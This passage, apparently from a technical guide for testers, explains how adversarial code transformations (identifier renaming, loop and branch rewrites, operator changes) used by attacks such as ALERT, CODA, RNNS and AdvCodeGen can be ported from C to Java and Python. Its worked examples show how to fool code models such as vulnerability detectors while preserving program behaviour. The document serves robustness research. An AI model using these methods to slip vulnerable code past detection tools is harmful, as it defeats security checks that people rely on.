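A tester can also use a large language model for some of the porting. The model can write a script that applies a rule, and the tester then runs the script on the whole dataset. The model can also rewrite each program directly, following a description of the rule.

#### Auto-SPT

*Auto-SPT* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the programs that apply its transformation rules. It prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro with five Python programs at a time, asking for a transformation that would work on all five and differ from those already proposed. Gemini then wrote 20 candidate Python scripts for each transformation, and *Auto-SPT* kept the script that scored best on a set of programs with unit tests. A script earned credit for a program only if the tests still passed, with more credit for rewritten programs that a clone detector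 rated as less similar to the original.

Hooda and colleagues counted how many of 1,000 Python programs each of the 20 new rules changed without breaking the tests. The count ranged from 11 for a rule that rotates variables through lambda functions to 840 for one that accumulates state with bitwise operations. A low count could mean that a rule rarely applies or that it often breaks the code.

They also had the model implement four familiar rules and compared the results with the hand-written versions from *ReCode*:

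| Rule | Hand-written | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Rename variables | 989 | 760 |
| Rewrite conditions | 680 | 458 |
| Exchange `for` and `while` | 621 | 706 |
| Swap `if` branches | 241 | 218 |

Hooda and colleagues describe the totals as roughly the same, but the hand-written version did better on three of the four rules. When renaming, the generated script broke or left unchanged at least 229 programs that a renaming rule could handle.

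The new rules made a much stronger attack. With CodeBERT as the clone detector, the distance between original and rewritten programs ranges from 0 (a clone) to 1 (unrelated code). The average distance was 0.947 with the new rules, compared with 0.243 with the four hand-written rules and 0.514 with the generated versions of those four. The search discarded rewritten programs that failed the equivalence check, so the gain did not come simply from accepting broken code.

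Hooda and colleagues tested the method only on Python, though they expect it to work for any language. In a port, it is mainly useful for finding rules that apply only to the target language.

#### AdvCodeGen

*AdvCodeGen* (Jung, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite C and C++ programs according to 19 rules: six for control statements, four that add nesting, four for identifiers and types, and five for operators. The tool uses Tree-sitter to find where the rules apply, picks one at random for each block, and prompts GPT-4o-mini to apply it while preserving the program's behaviour. It discards or regenerates any output whose parse tree contains ERROR or MISSING nodes, then tries the rest on the victim model.

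The attack succeeded on an average of 51.18% of vulnerable functions across six vulnerability detectors and two datasets, compared with 16.64% for CODA, the best of four older attacks. Part of that advantage came simply from having a language model rewrite the code. When Jung and colleagues asked for a transformed version without stating an attack goal, the average was already 33.94%. A tester who uses a language model to apply rules needs a similar baseline, which serves the same purpose as the control run for a tree printer.

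The two datasets have no unit tests, so Jung and colleagues measured validity on 160 C++ problems from HumanEval-X, a benchmark that does:

| Transformations applied in a row | Compiled | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 160 |
| 2 | 157 | 147 |
| 3 | 152 | 145 |
| 4 | 153 | 149 |

The reported average test success across all stages is 91.88%, but that figure matches the average of only the last three rows. All four rows average 93.9%. The four transformations used in the attack had a pass rate of 93.1%. HumanEval-X problems are short and self-contained, so the rate may be lower on functions from real projects, where the parser was the attack's only validity check.

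Some errors can come from the rules themselves. The rule that turns `if` into `switch` is written for a condition equal to 0 or 1. Applied literally to another condition, it changes the program:

```c
if (flags & 4) start(); else stop();
switch (flags & 4) { case 1: start(); break; default: stop(); }
```

When the flag is set, `flags & 4` equals 4, so the `if` calls `start()` and the `switch` calls `stop()`. Both lines parse and compile. Jung and colleagues traced other failures to renaming and type changes.

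The experiments included no Java or Python. Porting the method looks easy because most of it is in the prompt, but the tester would have to measure validity again in each language. An Auto-SPT script is easier to audit than AdvCodeGen's output because the tester can read the script once and run it on every program, while AdvCodeGen rewrites each program separately and may make a different mistake each time.

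## Renaming identifiers under three sets of scope rules

Renaming looks like the easiest rule to port, but the name binding it relies on follows different scope rules in each language. A tool that simply replaces every `n` in a file may also change structure members, method names and text inside strings. A safe renaming has five steps:

1. Find the binding, meaning the declaration, parameter or assignment that introduces the name.
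2. Collect every use of that binding, leaving out other things that happen to have the same spelling.
3. Choose a new name that the language allows.
4. Check for collision and capture. In a collision, two declarations in one scope end up with the same name. In a capture, a use ends up referring to a different declaration.
5. Rewrite the declaration and all its uses together, then resolve the names again to confirm that each use still refers to the same declaration.

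This C code prints 5, 6 and 7:

```c
int n = 5;
for (int i = 0; i < 3; i++) printf("%d\n", n + i);
```

If a tool renames `n` to `i`, the loop's own `i` captures the use of `n`, and the program prints 0, 2 and 4. The C compiler accepts this because an inner block may reuse a name from an outer one, but the Java compiler rejects the equivalent program. A Python loop has no scope of its own, so the two variables merge into one, and the program also prints 0, 2 and 4 without an error.

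Languages also differ in which names they allow. `new` is an ordinary variable name in C and Python but a keyword in Java. `in` is a common name for an input variable in Java but a keyword in Python. According to a comment in Pigweed's *reserved words*, a list covering several languages, no such list can be complete, because languages gain new keywords and standards such as POSIX reserve large groups of names. A tester should therefore take the keywords from the language version the dataset uses.

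### C: name spaces, macros and linkage

The C standard separates identifiers into labels, tags (the names that follow `struct`, `union` or `enum`), members, and ordinary identifiers, which include variables, functions and `typedef` names. A local variable `n` and the member in `p->n` are therefore unrelated, and a tool that renames one must not rename the other.

Macros can turn a variable's name into text:

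```c
#define SHOW(x) printf(#x " = %d\n", x)
SHOW(n);
```

If `n` is 5, this prints `n = 5`. Renaming `n` to `len` changes the program's output to `len = 5`. The standard `assert` macro also prints the text of a failed condition. A macro can also join a name to other characters. With `#define COUNT(x) x##_count`, `COUNT(n)` refers to `n_count`, and renaming `n` to `len` makes it refer to `len_count`.

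Macros can hide some uses of a variable. If a header defines `CHECK()` as `if (n < 0) return -1`, the function uses `n` wherever `CHECK()` appears. The new name may also be a macro. A variable named `EOF` will not compile if the program includes `stdio.h`, because the preprocessor replaces the name with a number. Running the preprocessor before and after the edit reveals these problems, but it requires the headers. Without them, a cautious tool can skip variables that appear inside `assert` or inside calls whose names are in capitals, the usual style for macros.

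Functions and global variables in C have external linkage by default, so other source files can refer to them by name. Renaming one requires changes in every file that uses it. The keyword `static` limits the name to one file. A tool must also recognise that `extern int n;` inside a function looks like a local declaration but refers to a variable defined elsewhere.

### Java: locals, fields and overriding

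The Java compiler catches many bad renamings of local variables. A method cannot redeclare one of its parameters as a local variable because the parameter would no longer be visible, as O'Reilly's *6.4. Shadowing and Obscuring*, an extract from the Java Language Specification, explains. The blog post *scope inner class local class* (2025) describes the same restriction for the parameters of a lambda, a small unnamed function:

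```java
int n = 3;
xs.forEach(x -> System.out.println(x + n));
```

In Java, renaming a local variable `n` to `x` causes a compile error if a lambda within its scope has a parameter named `x`. In Python, the same renaming would turn `lambda x: x + n` into `lambda x: x + x`, which runs but gives a different result.

Fields have no such protection. A local variable may have the same name as a field, in which case it shadows the field. InformIT's *Java Coding Guidelines for Reliability* warns that reusing a name in this way can make the outer one inaccessible. A renaming can introduce shadowing by accident:

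```java
class Counter {
    int total = 10;
    int add(int n) { return total + n; }
}
```

Suppose a Java object has a field `total` with the value 10, and its method `add(n)` returns `total + n`, so `add(1)` returns 11. If a tool renames the parameter `n` to `total`, the method returns `total + total`, where both names refer to the parameter, and `add(1)` returns 2. Writing `this.total + total` would restore the original behaviour. Constructors often contain the line `this.n = n;`, where the first `n` is a field and the second is a parameter, so a tool should rename only one of them.

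Renaming a Java method can change whether it overrides an inherited one. Pollock (2002), in *Test Your Understanding of Scope under Inheritance*, distinguishes overriding from shadowing and hiding when a parent and child class use the same name. If a class overrides `toString()` and a tool renames that method to `describe()`, the program may still compile, but printing an object will use the inherited `toString()`. The `@Override` annotation turns this mistake into a compile error, but programmers don't always include it. A renamed method can also accidentally override an inherited method that has the same name.

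Reflection lets a Java program find a field or method from a string at run time. Renaming the field `n` leaves `getDeclaredField("n")` unchanged, so the program compiles but fails when it reaches that call. The components of a record, which is a compact data class, look like parameters in the source code. However, Java creates a field and an accessor method for each component, as Oracle's *Chapter 6. Names* specifies, and the default `toString()` prints the component's name, so renaming a component changes the class's interface and its printed output.

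### Python: assignments and strings

Python has no variable declarations, so a tool must infer the scope from assignments. According to Python's *4. Execution model*, a chapter of the language reference, a name bound anywhere in a block is local to that block unless a `global` or `nonlocal` statement says otherwise. These statements connect the name to code outside the function:

```python
count = 0

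def tick():
    global count
    count += 1
```

Renaming the global variable `count` only inside `tick` makes the function fail when it runs, because the module has no variable with the new name. A `nonlocal` statement refers to a variable in an enclosing function, and the Python reference specifies a syntax error if that variable does not exist. If a tool renames a variable in only one of the two scopes, Python therefore reports the mistake before the code runs with `nonlocal` but not with `global`.

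Classes also work differently from Java:

```python
n = 1

class Box:
    n = 2
    def get(self):
        return n
```

`get` returns 1 because, according to the Python reference, names in a class block are not visible inside its methods. In Java, a plain `n` inside a method can refer to the class's field, so a name resolver ported from Java would link the `n` in `get` to the wrong variable.

Python programs often use names as data:

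- A caller can pass an argument by name, as in `room(text, n=80)`. Renaming the parameter breaks this call.
- `getattr(box, "n")` looks up an attribute from a string, much like reflection in Java. The string may also come from a file or be assembled while the program runs.
- `f"{n=}"` produces the variable's name as well as its value. If `n` is 80, the result changes from `n=80` to `len=80` after a renaming.

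An f-string such as `f"{n}"` also uses the variable `n`. Before Python 3.12, the standard tokenizer returned the whole f-string as a single string, so a token-based tool would miss this use, but the `ast` module finds it. The module also stores the `n=` in `f"{n=}"` as plain text. A tool that renames `n` to `len` in the tree and prints the result therefore gets `f'n={len!r}'`, which keeps the original output. A tool that edits the source text has to replace `{n=}` with `n={len!r}` itself.

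Python also alters private names, which begin with two underscores, when they are defined in a class. This name mangling happens before Python generates code, according to the source code of Ruff, a Python code checker from Astral. Inside a class `Buffer`, `self.__n` becomes `self._Buffer__n`. Renaming the public attribute `n` to `__n` therefore breaks code outside the class that uses `b.__n`, even if the tool updates every occurrence. Renaming the class also changes the mangled name, which breaks any code that contains `_Buffer__n` as a string.

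### Renaming `n` to `len`

In CODA's published C example, the attack renames `n` to `len` in a sorting function. The new name is safe there because the function never calls another function named `len`. The following function does. It calculates how much space remains in a text of at most `n` characters:

```c
int room(Buffer *a, int n) { return n - len(a); }
```

The Java and Python versions contain the same calculation:

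```java
int room(String a, int n) { return n - len(a); }
```

```python
def room(a, n):
    return n - len(a)
```

The C and Java versions assume that the programmer has defined a `len` function or method, while Python has one built in. Renaming `n` to `len` produces `len - len(a)` in all three languages, with different results.

In C, the program does not compile. Variables and functions share a name space, so the parameter hides the function and the call refers to an integer.

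In Java, the program works as before. Oracle specifies that a name's context distinguishes variables from methods, so `len` is the parameter and `len(a)` is still a method call. Oracle also lists `len` among the conventional names for local variables.

In Python, the function parses and compiles but raises a `TypeError` when it runs. Python searches local and global names before built-ins, so it finds the integer first. If a function contains `k = len(a)` and a tool renames `k` to `len`, Python raises an `UnboundLocalError` instead, because the assignment makes `len` local throughout the function and the call comes before `len` has a value.

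Checking that the new name does not already occur would catch the problem if the check covers every identifier in the function, including the names of called functions. A check that covers only variables, or only names that the program defines, as MHM's does, would miss it. Tian and colleagues require the new name to be absent from the target program, and ALERT requires a name that has never occurred in the code. Taken literally, both conditions rule out `len` here. The name extractor used in a port must include the names of called functions, which an extractor written to find variables may leave out.

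A filter for new Python names needs to exclude built-in names as well as keywords. The tool xsdata, which generates Python classes, originally checked new names only against a list of keywords. A later version added some built-in names, including `list`, `dict` and `str`, but not `len`. Python's `builtins` module provides the full list of built-in names for the version in use.

In Java, the full-identifier check rejects some harmless names, but this is usually a minor problem because the attack can try another name. Using the same check in all three languages also keeps the sets of possible names more comparable. If the variable is global, the check must cover the whole file. Python contest programs often put much of their code outside any function, and a global variable named `len` affects every function in the file that calls `len()`.

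### Fields and parameters in an extracted method

Renaming a local variable requires no changes outside the function. Other identifiers may also appear elsewhere in the project, in code that a dataset like Devign leaves out. The table shows what else a tool must change when it renames them.

| Renamed identifier | C | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local variable | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
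| Parameter | Nothing | Usually nothing, but some frameworks read parameter names | Calls that pass the argument by name |
| Field or attribute | All code that uses the structure member | All code that uses the field, including through reflection | All code that uses the attribute, including through strings |
| Function or method | All callers | All callers and related overriding methods | All callers, related overriding methods and uses through strings |

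Consider this extracted Java method:

```java
int free() { return cap - used; }
```

The method declares neither `cap` nor `used`, so they are probably fields. Suppose a tool renames `cap` to `size` in this method alone. If the class has no `size`, the code no longer compiles. If the class inherits a field named `size`, the code may compile and return a different number. Checking the extracted method for existing names cannot find this problem because `size` does not occur there.

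The edit can reasonably be treated as a renaming across the whole project if the project could be changed consistently. A model that reads only the method would receive the same text either way, so its wrong answer would still be a fault. This reasoning fails when something outside the project fixes the name. For example, a Java library may call a method named `toString`, or a saved data file may contain the name of a field.

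*An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) tested renaming only method names and parameters, using 4,000 Java functions for each of three tasks. The edits affected code summarisation, where a model describes what a function does, far more than clone detection or vulnerability detection. A method's name is a useful clue for summarisation because it often states the method's purpose. But the datasets contain isolated functions, so nobody can run the renamed methods with their original callers.

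ALERT avoids most of this difficulty by extracting only local variables that the snippet defines and initialises. Even so, one of its published C examples renames a parameter, `buffer`, to `queue`. This is safe in C because callers pass arguments by position. A Python port should not rename parameters unless it can update every call or the function accepts them only by position, which programmers can require by placing a `/` after them in the function definition.

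### How ALERT and RNNS choose names

Once a tool can rename safely, it still needs a source of new names. MHM's random draw replaced `buffer` with `qmp_async_cmd_handler` in the function where ALERT chose `queue`. ALERT instead asks a language model for names that suit the surrounding code. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* describes the process:

1. Split the name into pieces that the model recognises. For example, `index2dict` becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`.
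2. Hide the pieces and ask CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT to predict replacements from the context.
3. Represent the original and proposed names as vectors and rank the proposals by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.
4. Keep the 30 highest-ranked of 60 candidates for each occurrence, combine the lists, and remove keywords and invalid names.

ALERT first tries these names greedily, starting with the variables that most affect the model's answer. If this fails, it uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and modifies promising sets of renamings.

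RNNS takes its candidates from real code. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, collected all variable names from a dataset and converted each name v into a vector E(v). The attack then uses the result of earlier renamings to decide where to look next:

d ← 0.8d + 0.2(E(current) − E(previous))

target = E(current) + d

Here, "current" is the best name so far, "previous" is the one it replaced, and d is a running average of the direction of change. If moving from one name to another lowered the model's confidence, RNNS searches further in roughly the same direction. It considers only names whose cosine similarity to the original is above 0.85 and whose length differs from it by fewer than four characters, and tests the 60 closest to the target. Removing these two limits raised the success rate on all 18 models tested,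 but the new names were less similar to the originals.

Both methods are fairly easy to port from C. ALERT already extracts variables from C, Java and Python with tree-sitter, and RNNS can build a new collection from any dataset, given a suitable parser. Both use models trained on CodeSearchNet, which includes Java and Python but not C. Their suggestions may therefore suit Java and Python better than C, although neither experiment isolates this effect.

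### Naming conventions

A name can be legal in a language and still not follow its usual style. For Java, Oracle recommends short, lower-case names for local variables and names such as `MAX_RADIX` for constants. Java programmers usually write longer variable names in camelCase, as in `maxIndex`. PEP 8, the Python style guide, recommends snake_case, as in `max_index`. C has no single convention, so names from different C projects may follow different styles.

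In the RNNS experiments, two attacks broke these conventions on the same Java program. ALERT renamed two local variables to `MATRIX` and `DAYS`, which look like constants, and MHM introduced `number_array`, which looks more like Python or C. RNNS changed only `b` to `h`. ALERT's names are surprising because its language model is supposed to produce names that fit the context.

Foreign-looking names also make results harder to interpret. Du and colleagues suggest that random renaming may succeed because it produces code unlike the model's training data. If a Java model fails after a tester introduces `max_index`, the cause could be the words in the name or the underscore. Testing `maxIndex` in the same place would help show which.

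A port can reduce the problem by collecting names from code in the target language. If it must reuse C names, it can split them into words and rejoin them in the target language's naming style. The tool should check for collisions after this conversion, because two different C names, such as `max_index` and `maxIndex`, can both become `maxIndex` in Java.

### How natural the new names look

Readable names matter if a tester wants examples that could plausibly appear in a real project. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* cites an earlier finding that 21.7% of patches in Eclipse and Mozilla projects were rejected for bad names or broken coding conventions.

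Four people with at least four years of programming experience compared the original and renamed versions of 100 short C functions, with the changes highlighted. Without knowing which attack had produced each change, they rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the new name looked natural and preserved the original meaning. ALERT averaged 3.95, far above the original MHM, for which the paper reports 2.18 in its introduction and 1.86 in its results.

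The study also included a version of MHM that used ALERT's candidate names. It was rated only slightly lower than ALERT, so the choice of candidates seems to explain most of the improvement in naturalness. A tester could therefore get more readable examples by changing MHM's list of names without changing its search.

These ratings cover only C, because the original MHM could not process the other languages. Tian and colleagues later ran a similar study with programs from all five of their tasks, including 30 in Java and 30 in Python. CODA and ALERT both scored about 4.5, compared with 2.94 for CARROT. These scores combine the languages, so they do not show whether the names looked equally natural in each.

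More natural names may make an attack less effective. Du and colleagues compared five attacks using automatic measures, including the number of changed identifiers and the similarity between the original and renamed code. MHM and another random-renaming attack succeeded most often but changed the code most. ALERT and ACCENT, which choose similar names, stayed closer to the original. A tester comparing C with Java or Python should therefore choose names the same way in each language. Otherwise, a model may appear weaker in one language only because the attack used stranger names there.

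## Rewriting loops, branches and expressions

Renaming leaves a program's structure alone. The CODA attack, which imitates programs that the model assigns to another class, rewrites the structure first and renames afterwards. Its structural rules are a useful C baseline because they are few and cover common constructs. Tian and colleagues count 20 specific rules in four categories:

- **Loops:** exchange `for` and `while`.
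- **Branches:** turn an `if`-`else` chain into separate `if` statements, or the reverse.
- **Calculation:** expand or contract operators such as `++`, `+=` and `<<=`, so that `i += 1` becomes `i = i + 1`.
- **Constants:** replace a constant with a variable that holds the same value.

CODA sets the probability of applying a rule by counting both forms of a construct in the programs it imitates. If those programs contain 30 `while` loops and 10 `for` loops, CODA converts each `for` loop in the target with a probability of 30/40, or 0.75. A Python port must disable the `while`-to-`for` conversion regardless of the counts.

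Tian and colleagues describe the rules as general to languages such as C, C++ and Java, and note that Python has no `++` or `--`. This is true of the syntax, but the loop, branch and calculation rules all have cases where the new program behaves differently from the original or does not compile, and those cases differ between C and Java. Published rules can also be wrong in C. Hort and colleagues ran 39 published rules on C and C++ functions, checked the results by hand, and found that 23 of the rules changed what the code did.

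### Loops that contain `continue`

This C code adds up the array 3, -1, 4 but skips negative numbers:

```c
int a[] = {3, -1, 4};
int s = 0, i;
for (i = 0; i < 3; i++) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
    s += a[i];
}
```

The sum is 7. A simple version of the loop rule moves `i = 0` in front of the loop and `i++` to the end of the body:

```c
i = 0;
while (i < 3) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
    s += a[i];
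    i++;
}
```

The new loop adds 3 and moves on to index 1. The value there is -1, so `continue` jumps back to the condition without reaching `i++`, and the index stays at 1 forever. In a `for` loop, `continue` runs the update before the next test, but a `while` loop has no update step. The same happens in Java and in a Python `while` loop built this way from `for i in range(3)`.

One repair copies the update in front of each `continue`:

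```c
while (i < 3) {
    if (a[i] < 0) { i++; continue; }
    s += a[i];
    i++;
}
```

Without the braces, only `i++` would depend on the condition, and the `continue` would run for every element. The tool must also copy the update only before a `continue` that belongs to this loop. A `continue` inside a nested loop usually belongs to that loop, but Java's labelled form, `continue outer;`, can refer to the outer one.

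Another repair removes the `continue` altogether. *AST-Based Automated Elimination of break and continue Statements in Java Code* (2026) replaces it with a flag that starts each pass as true. Where the program would have skipped the rest of the body, it sets the flag to false, and an `if` around the remaining statements checks the flag:

```java
while (i < 3) {
    boolean keep = true;
    if (a[i] < 0) keep = false;
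    if (keep) s += a[i];
    i++;
}
```

The tool should remove the `continue` before it converts the `for` loop. If it converts the loop first, `i++` becomes one of the remaining statements and ends up inside the `if`, so the loop gets stuck again.

Copying the update can also fail when the loop body has a `finally` block, which Java and Python run on the way out of a `try` block. Suppose the `continue` is inside a `try` and the `finally` block prints `i`. The original loop prints 0, 1 and 2. With `i++` copied in front of the `continue`, it prints 0, 2 and 2. *Treating for-Loops as First-Class Citizens in Proofs* (2020), on proofs about Java programs, makes the related point that a sound transformation has to track early exits from the loop body and treat `finally` blocks separately. C has no `finally`, so a rule written for C won't cover this case.

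If the body of a `for` loop always ends in `break` or `return`, the moved `i++` is unreachable. C accepts this, but the Java compiler rejects it.

The safest course is to skip loops that the tool cannot handle. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents 51 rules for Java and C. Its loop rule checks each `continue` and skips loops whose control flow it cannot preserve.

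The reverse rule is simpler in C and Java. Turning `while (i < 3)` into `for (; i < 3; )` leaves the body unchanged, so `continue` behaves as before. A more natural-looking version moves `i++` into the header, but a `continue` that used to skip the increment now runs it.

### The value of the index after the loop

A program may use the index after the loop has finished, for example to check how far a search got. The table shows the index's value after the loop over three elements.

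| Loop | C | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| `for`, with `i` declared before the loop | 3 | 3 | 2, using `range(3)` |
| `for`, with `i` declared in the header | Not visible | Not visible | No such form |
| `while` | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A variable declared in the header of a C or Java `for` loop goes out of scope when the loop ends. Converting the loop to a `while` loop moves the declaration in front of it, so the variable stays in scope for the rest of the enclosing block. If a block has two loops that each start with `int i = 0`, converting both declares `i` twice in that block, which neither language allows. Even one conversion can hide another variable, such as a Java field called `i` that the method uses later. Putting each new declaration and its loop inside their own pair of braces prevents both problems.

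In Python, converting a range loop in the usual way changes the final value from 2 to 3. It can also change what happens when the range is empty, because the original loop never assigns `i` and the `while` version sets it to 0. A separate counter avoids both differences:

```python
k = 0
stop = len(a)
while k < stop:
    i = k
    k += 1
    if a[i] < 0:
        continue
    s += a[i]
```

The counter advances before the `continue`, so the loop cannot get stuck. The body can assign to `i` without affecting the next pass, as in the original. Storing `len(a)` in `stop` matters if the body changes the list, because a `range` fixes its limit at the start. A loop with `while k < len(a)` would recheck the length on each pass and could run forever if the body kept appending elements.

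Most Python loops iterate over elements rather than indexes. The general conversion calls `iter` to get an iterator and `next` to fetch each item, and stops when `next` raises `StopIteration`. The `try` block should contain only the call to `next`, because otherwise it could also catch a `StopIteration` that the loop body raises for another reason. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) warns that a program can redefine `iter` and `next`, since both are ordinary built-ins. It applies its rules to whole Python repositories, where even a rare unsafe case is likely to turn up.

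### From `if`-`else` to separate `if` statements

CODA's branch rule repeats the condition in negated form. It turns

```c
if (x < 0) { x = -x; } else { x = x + 10; }
```

into

```c
if (x < 0) { x = -x; }
if (!(x < 0)) { x = x + 10; }
```

If `x` is -1, the original sets it to 1. The new version also sets it to 1, which makes the second condition true, so it then adds 10 and ends with 11. This happens in C, Java and Python. The rule is safe only if the first body does not change anything that the condition reads, or if it always leaves the function or loop. The condition must also have no side effects, because the program now evaluates it twice.

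Checking whether the body changes the condition is harder than looking for assignments to `x`. In C, the body may change `x` through a pointer. In Java and Python, a method call may change a field that the condition reads.

Saving the result of the condition avoids this analysis. In Java, the tool can write `boolean neg = x < 0;` and test `neg` and `!neg`. C and Python need more care because their conditions can be values of other types. If `d` is 0.5, `if (d)` is true in C, but `int t = d;` stores 0. Writing `int t = !!d;` stores 1. In Python, the saved value may itself change:

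```python
if xs:
    xs.clear()
else:
    xs.append(0)
```

If `xs` starts as `[3]`, this code leaves it empty. If the tool writes `t = xs` and tests `t` and then `not t`, the list is already empty at the second test, so the program appends 0. The tool should save `bool(xs)` instead.

Java may reject the rewritten code even when its behaviour would be correct:

```java
int sign(int x) {
    if (x < 0) return -1;
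    if (!(x < 0)) return 1;
}
```

One of the two conditions must be true, but the Java compiler does not check for this and reports a missing return statement. It also reports an error if the two branches give a variable its first value and the program reads that variable afterwards. The same code compiles in C and runs in Python. This is the clearest exception to the claim that the branch rule applies to C, C++ and Java alike, and a tool that only parses its output will not detect these errors.

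The reverse rule, which joins separate `if` statements with `else`, needs proof that the conditions cannot both be true. When `x` is 6, `if (x > 0) f();` followed by `if (x > 5) g();` calls both functions, but joining them with `else` leaves only the call to `f`. Few other attacks have a tested implementation to copy. Hort and colleagues found the conversion to separate `if` statements in only one of 28 publications.

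### Expanding `+=`

The statements `x += y` and `x = x + y` do the same thing when both variables are plain integers of the same type. The tool must group the right-hand side with parentheses, so `x *= y + 1` becomes `x = x * (y + 1)`. Each language has its own exceptions.

In C, the expansion fails if the left side has side effects. Take the array 3, -1, 4 again and a function `pos()` that returns 0 on its first call and 1 on its second:

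```c
a[pos()] += 10;
a[pos()] = a[pos()] + 10;
```

The `+=` version calls `pos()` once and changes the array to 13, -1, 4. The expanded version calls it twice, and C does not specify the order of the two calls, so the result may be 9, -1, 4 or 3, 13, 4.

Java and Python also call the function twice, but each fixes the evaluation order. Java evaluates the left side first and always gives 9, -1, 4. Python evaluates the right side of an assignment first and always gives 3, 13, 4. In all three languages, the rewrite therefore requires a left side with no side effects. A multithreaded C program needs another check, because `+=` on an `_Atomic` variable is indivisible and the expanded form is not.

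Java's `+=` also contains a hidden cast:

```java
int x = 10;
x += 0.5;        // x is still 10
x = x + 0.5;     // does not compile
```

In Java, when `x` is an `int`, `x += 0.5` computes the sum as a `double` and converts it back to an `int`. An ordinary assignment needs an explicit cast for that conversion, so the correct expansion is `x = (int) (x + 0.5)`. Expanding `b += 1` also requires a cast when `b` is a `byte`, so the tool has to know the variable's type.

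In Python, the difference shows up when two names refer to the same list:

```python
a = [3, -1]
b = a
b += [4]         # a is now [3, -1, 4]
```

With `b = b + [4]` in the last line, Python builds a new list for `b`, and `a` remains `[3, -1]`. Expanding `+=` causes the same problem in a function that uses it on a list passed in by the caller. The function may still return the correct value while the caller's list is wrong, so a test that checks only return values can miss the error. A Python port should expand `+=` only where it can show that the left side is a number, a string or another immutable built-in type.

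Contracting `x = x + y` to `x += y` is safer in Java than the reverse expansion, because code that compiles without a cast before the contraction doesn't need one after it. In Python, both changes have the same problem with lists.

### Swapping operands

CODA does not swap operands, but several other C rule sets do. Rath and colleagues refuse to swap a comparison such as `f() < x`, because `f()` might change `x`. Suppose `x` is 1, and `f()` sets it to 5 and returns 2:

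| Expression | C | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| `f() < x` | True or false | True | True |
| `x > f()` | True or false | False | False |

Rewriting `f() < x` as `x > f()` can change the result if `f()` modifies `x`. For example, `x` might start at 1, and `f()` might set it to 5 and return 2. Java and Python evaluate operands from left to right, so the original compares 2 with 5 and is true, while the rewritten version compares 1 with 2 and is false. C leaves the order to the compiler, so either version can be true or false. Testing the change with one C compiler may show no difference, even though another compiler would produce one.

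Python programs can also define what an operator does. `a + b` normally calls the `__add__` method of `a`, while `b + a` calls that of `b`, and the two methods can return different results. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* lists custom `__add__` methods among the cases where addition does not commute. Java does not let programmers redefine operators, so once a tool has ruled out side effects, it only needs to check the types of both operands before swapping them.

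The operands of `&&` and `||` should normally stay where they are. In `i < n && a[i] > 0`, the left side stops the program from reading past the end of the array. If the tool swaps the two sides, C may read unrelated memory, and Java and Python raise an exception.

### Division, shifts and overflow

Some C rules replace one arithmetic operation with another that gives the same result. Negative numbers and very large numbers can break these rules.

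| Calculation | C | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| -7 divided by 2 | -3 | -3 | -4 with `//`, -3.5 with `/` |
| Remainder, `-7 % 2` | -1 | -1 | 1 |
| Right shift, `-7 >> 1` | Usually -4, but the compiler decides | -4 | -4 |
| 2147483647 + 1, in a 32-bit `int` | Undefined | -2147483648 | 2147483648 (integers have no fixed size) |

C and Java round integer division towards zero, while Python's `//` rounds down. The remainder depends on the quotient, so it can differ too. For example, dividing -7 by 2 gives -3 with a remainder of -1 in C and Java, but -4 with a remainder of 1 in Python.

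Replacing division by 2 with a right shift is therefore wrong in C and Java but right in Python:

```java
x / 2      // -3 when x is -7
x >> 1     // -4
```

```python
x // 2     # -4 when x is -7
x >> 1     # -4
```

In Python, both expressions round down, so they agree for every integer. In C and Java, the rewrite is safe only when `x` cannot be negative. Changing the odd-number test `x % 2 == 1` to `x % 2 != 0` is also safe for Python integers, but in C and Java the first expression is false for -7 and the second is true.

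C and Java also handle signed integer overflow differently. In C, overflow is undefined behaviour, so the standard allows any result and compilers may optimise on the assumption that it never happens. In Java, the result wraps around to the other end of the range. For example, if `x` is 2147483647 and `y` and `z` are both 1, then `x + y - z` overflows on the addition in Java, wraps back on the subtraction and returns 2147483647. Rewriting the expression as `x - z + y` gives the same answer, so this regrouping is safe for Java integers. In C, `x + y - z` is undefined for these values but `x - z + y` is not, so rewriting the second expression as the first could introduce undefined behaviour into a correct program.

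The differences in the table do not affect CODA's calculation rules, which keep the operator and change only the form of the assignment. They matter for rules that exchange operators and for the choice of test inputs. A test that uses only small positive numbers would miss every difference except the fraction from Python's `/`.

### Constructs without a direct match

#### Do-while loops

C and Java have `do`-`while` loops, which run the body once before testing the condition. Python does not, so a port loses any rule that looks for or produces one. Xu and colleagues convert `do B while (P);` into a `while (true)` loop that ends with `if (!P) break;`. As with `for` loops, `continue` is the difficulty. This C loop counts the numbers that are not negative:

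```c
do {
    if (a[i++] < 0) continue;
    n++;
} while (i < 3);
```

In the original loop, `continue` jumps to the loop condition. In a simple `while (true)` version, it skips the condition and starts another pass. Both versions count two numbers in the array 3, -1, 4, because the last number is positive and the program reaches the condition. On 3, 4, -1, the new version skips the final check of the condition and reads beyond the array. A test that used only the first array would not catch the faulty rewriting rule.

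#### Switch statements

Hort and colleagues found six publications with a rule that turns `switch` into `if`-`else`, and four with the reverse. Rabin, Bui and colleagues applied the `switch`-to-`if` rule to Java in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (2020). The main hazard in C and Java is `break`, which exits the innermost enclosing `switch` or loop. Moving `if (k == 0) break;` from a loop into a `switch` inside that loop can therefore make it exit only the `switch`.

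Python's `match` statement doesn't have this problem, because a `break` inside it still leaves the surrounding loop. But if a tool turns `if x == LIMIT:` into a `match` on `x` with `case LIMIT:`, the case matches any value and assigns it to `LIMIT`. If the case contains a number or a dotted name such as `config.LIMIT` instead, Python compares it with `x`.

In Java, strings need an extra check before `==` comparisons are converted to a `switch` or the reverse. `s == "a"` tests whether two references point to the same string object, but a `switch` on `s` compares the characters, so the conversion can change the result even though the code looks equivalent.

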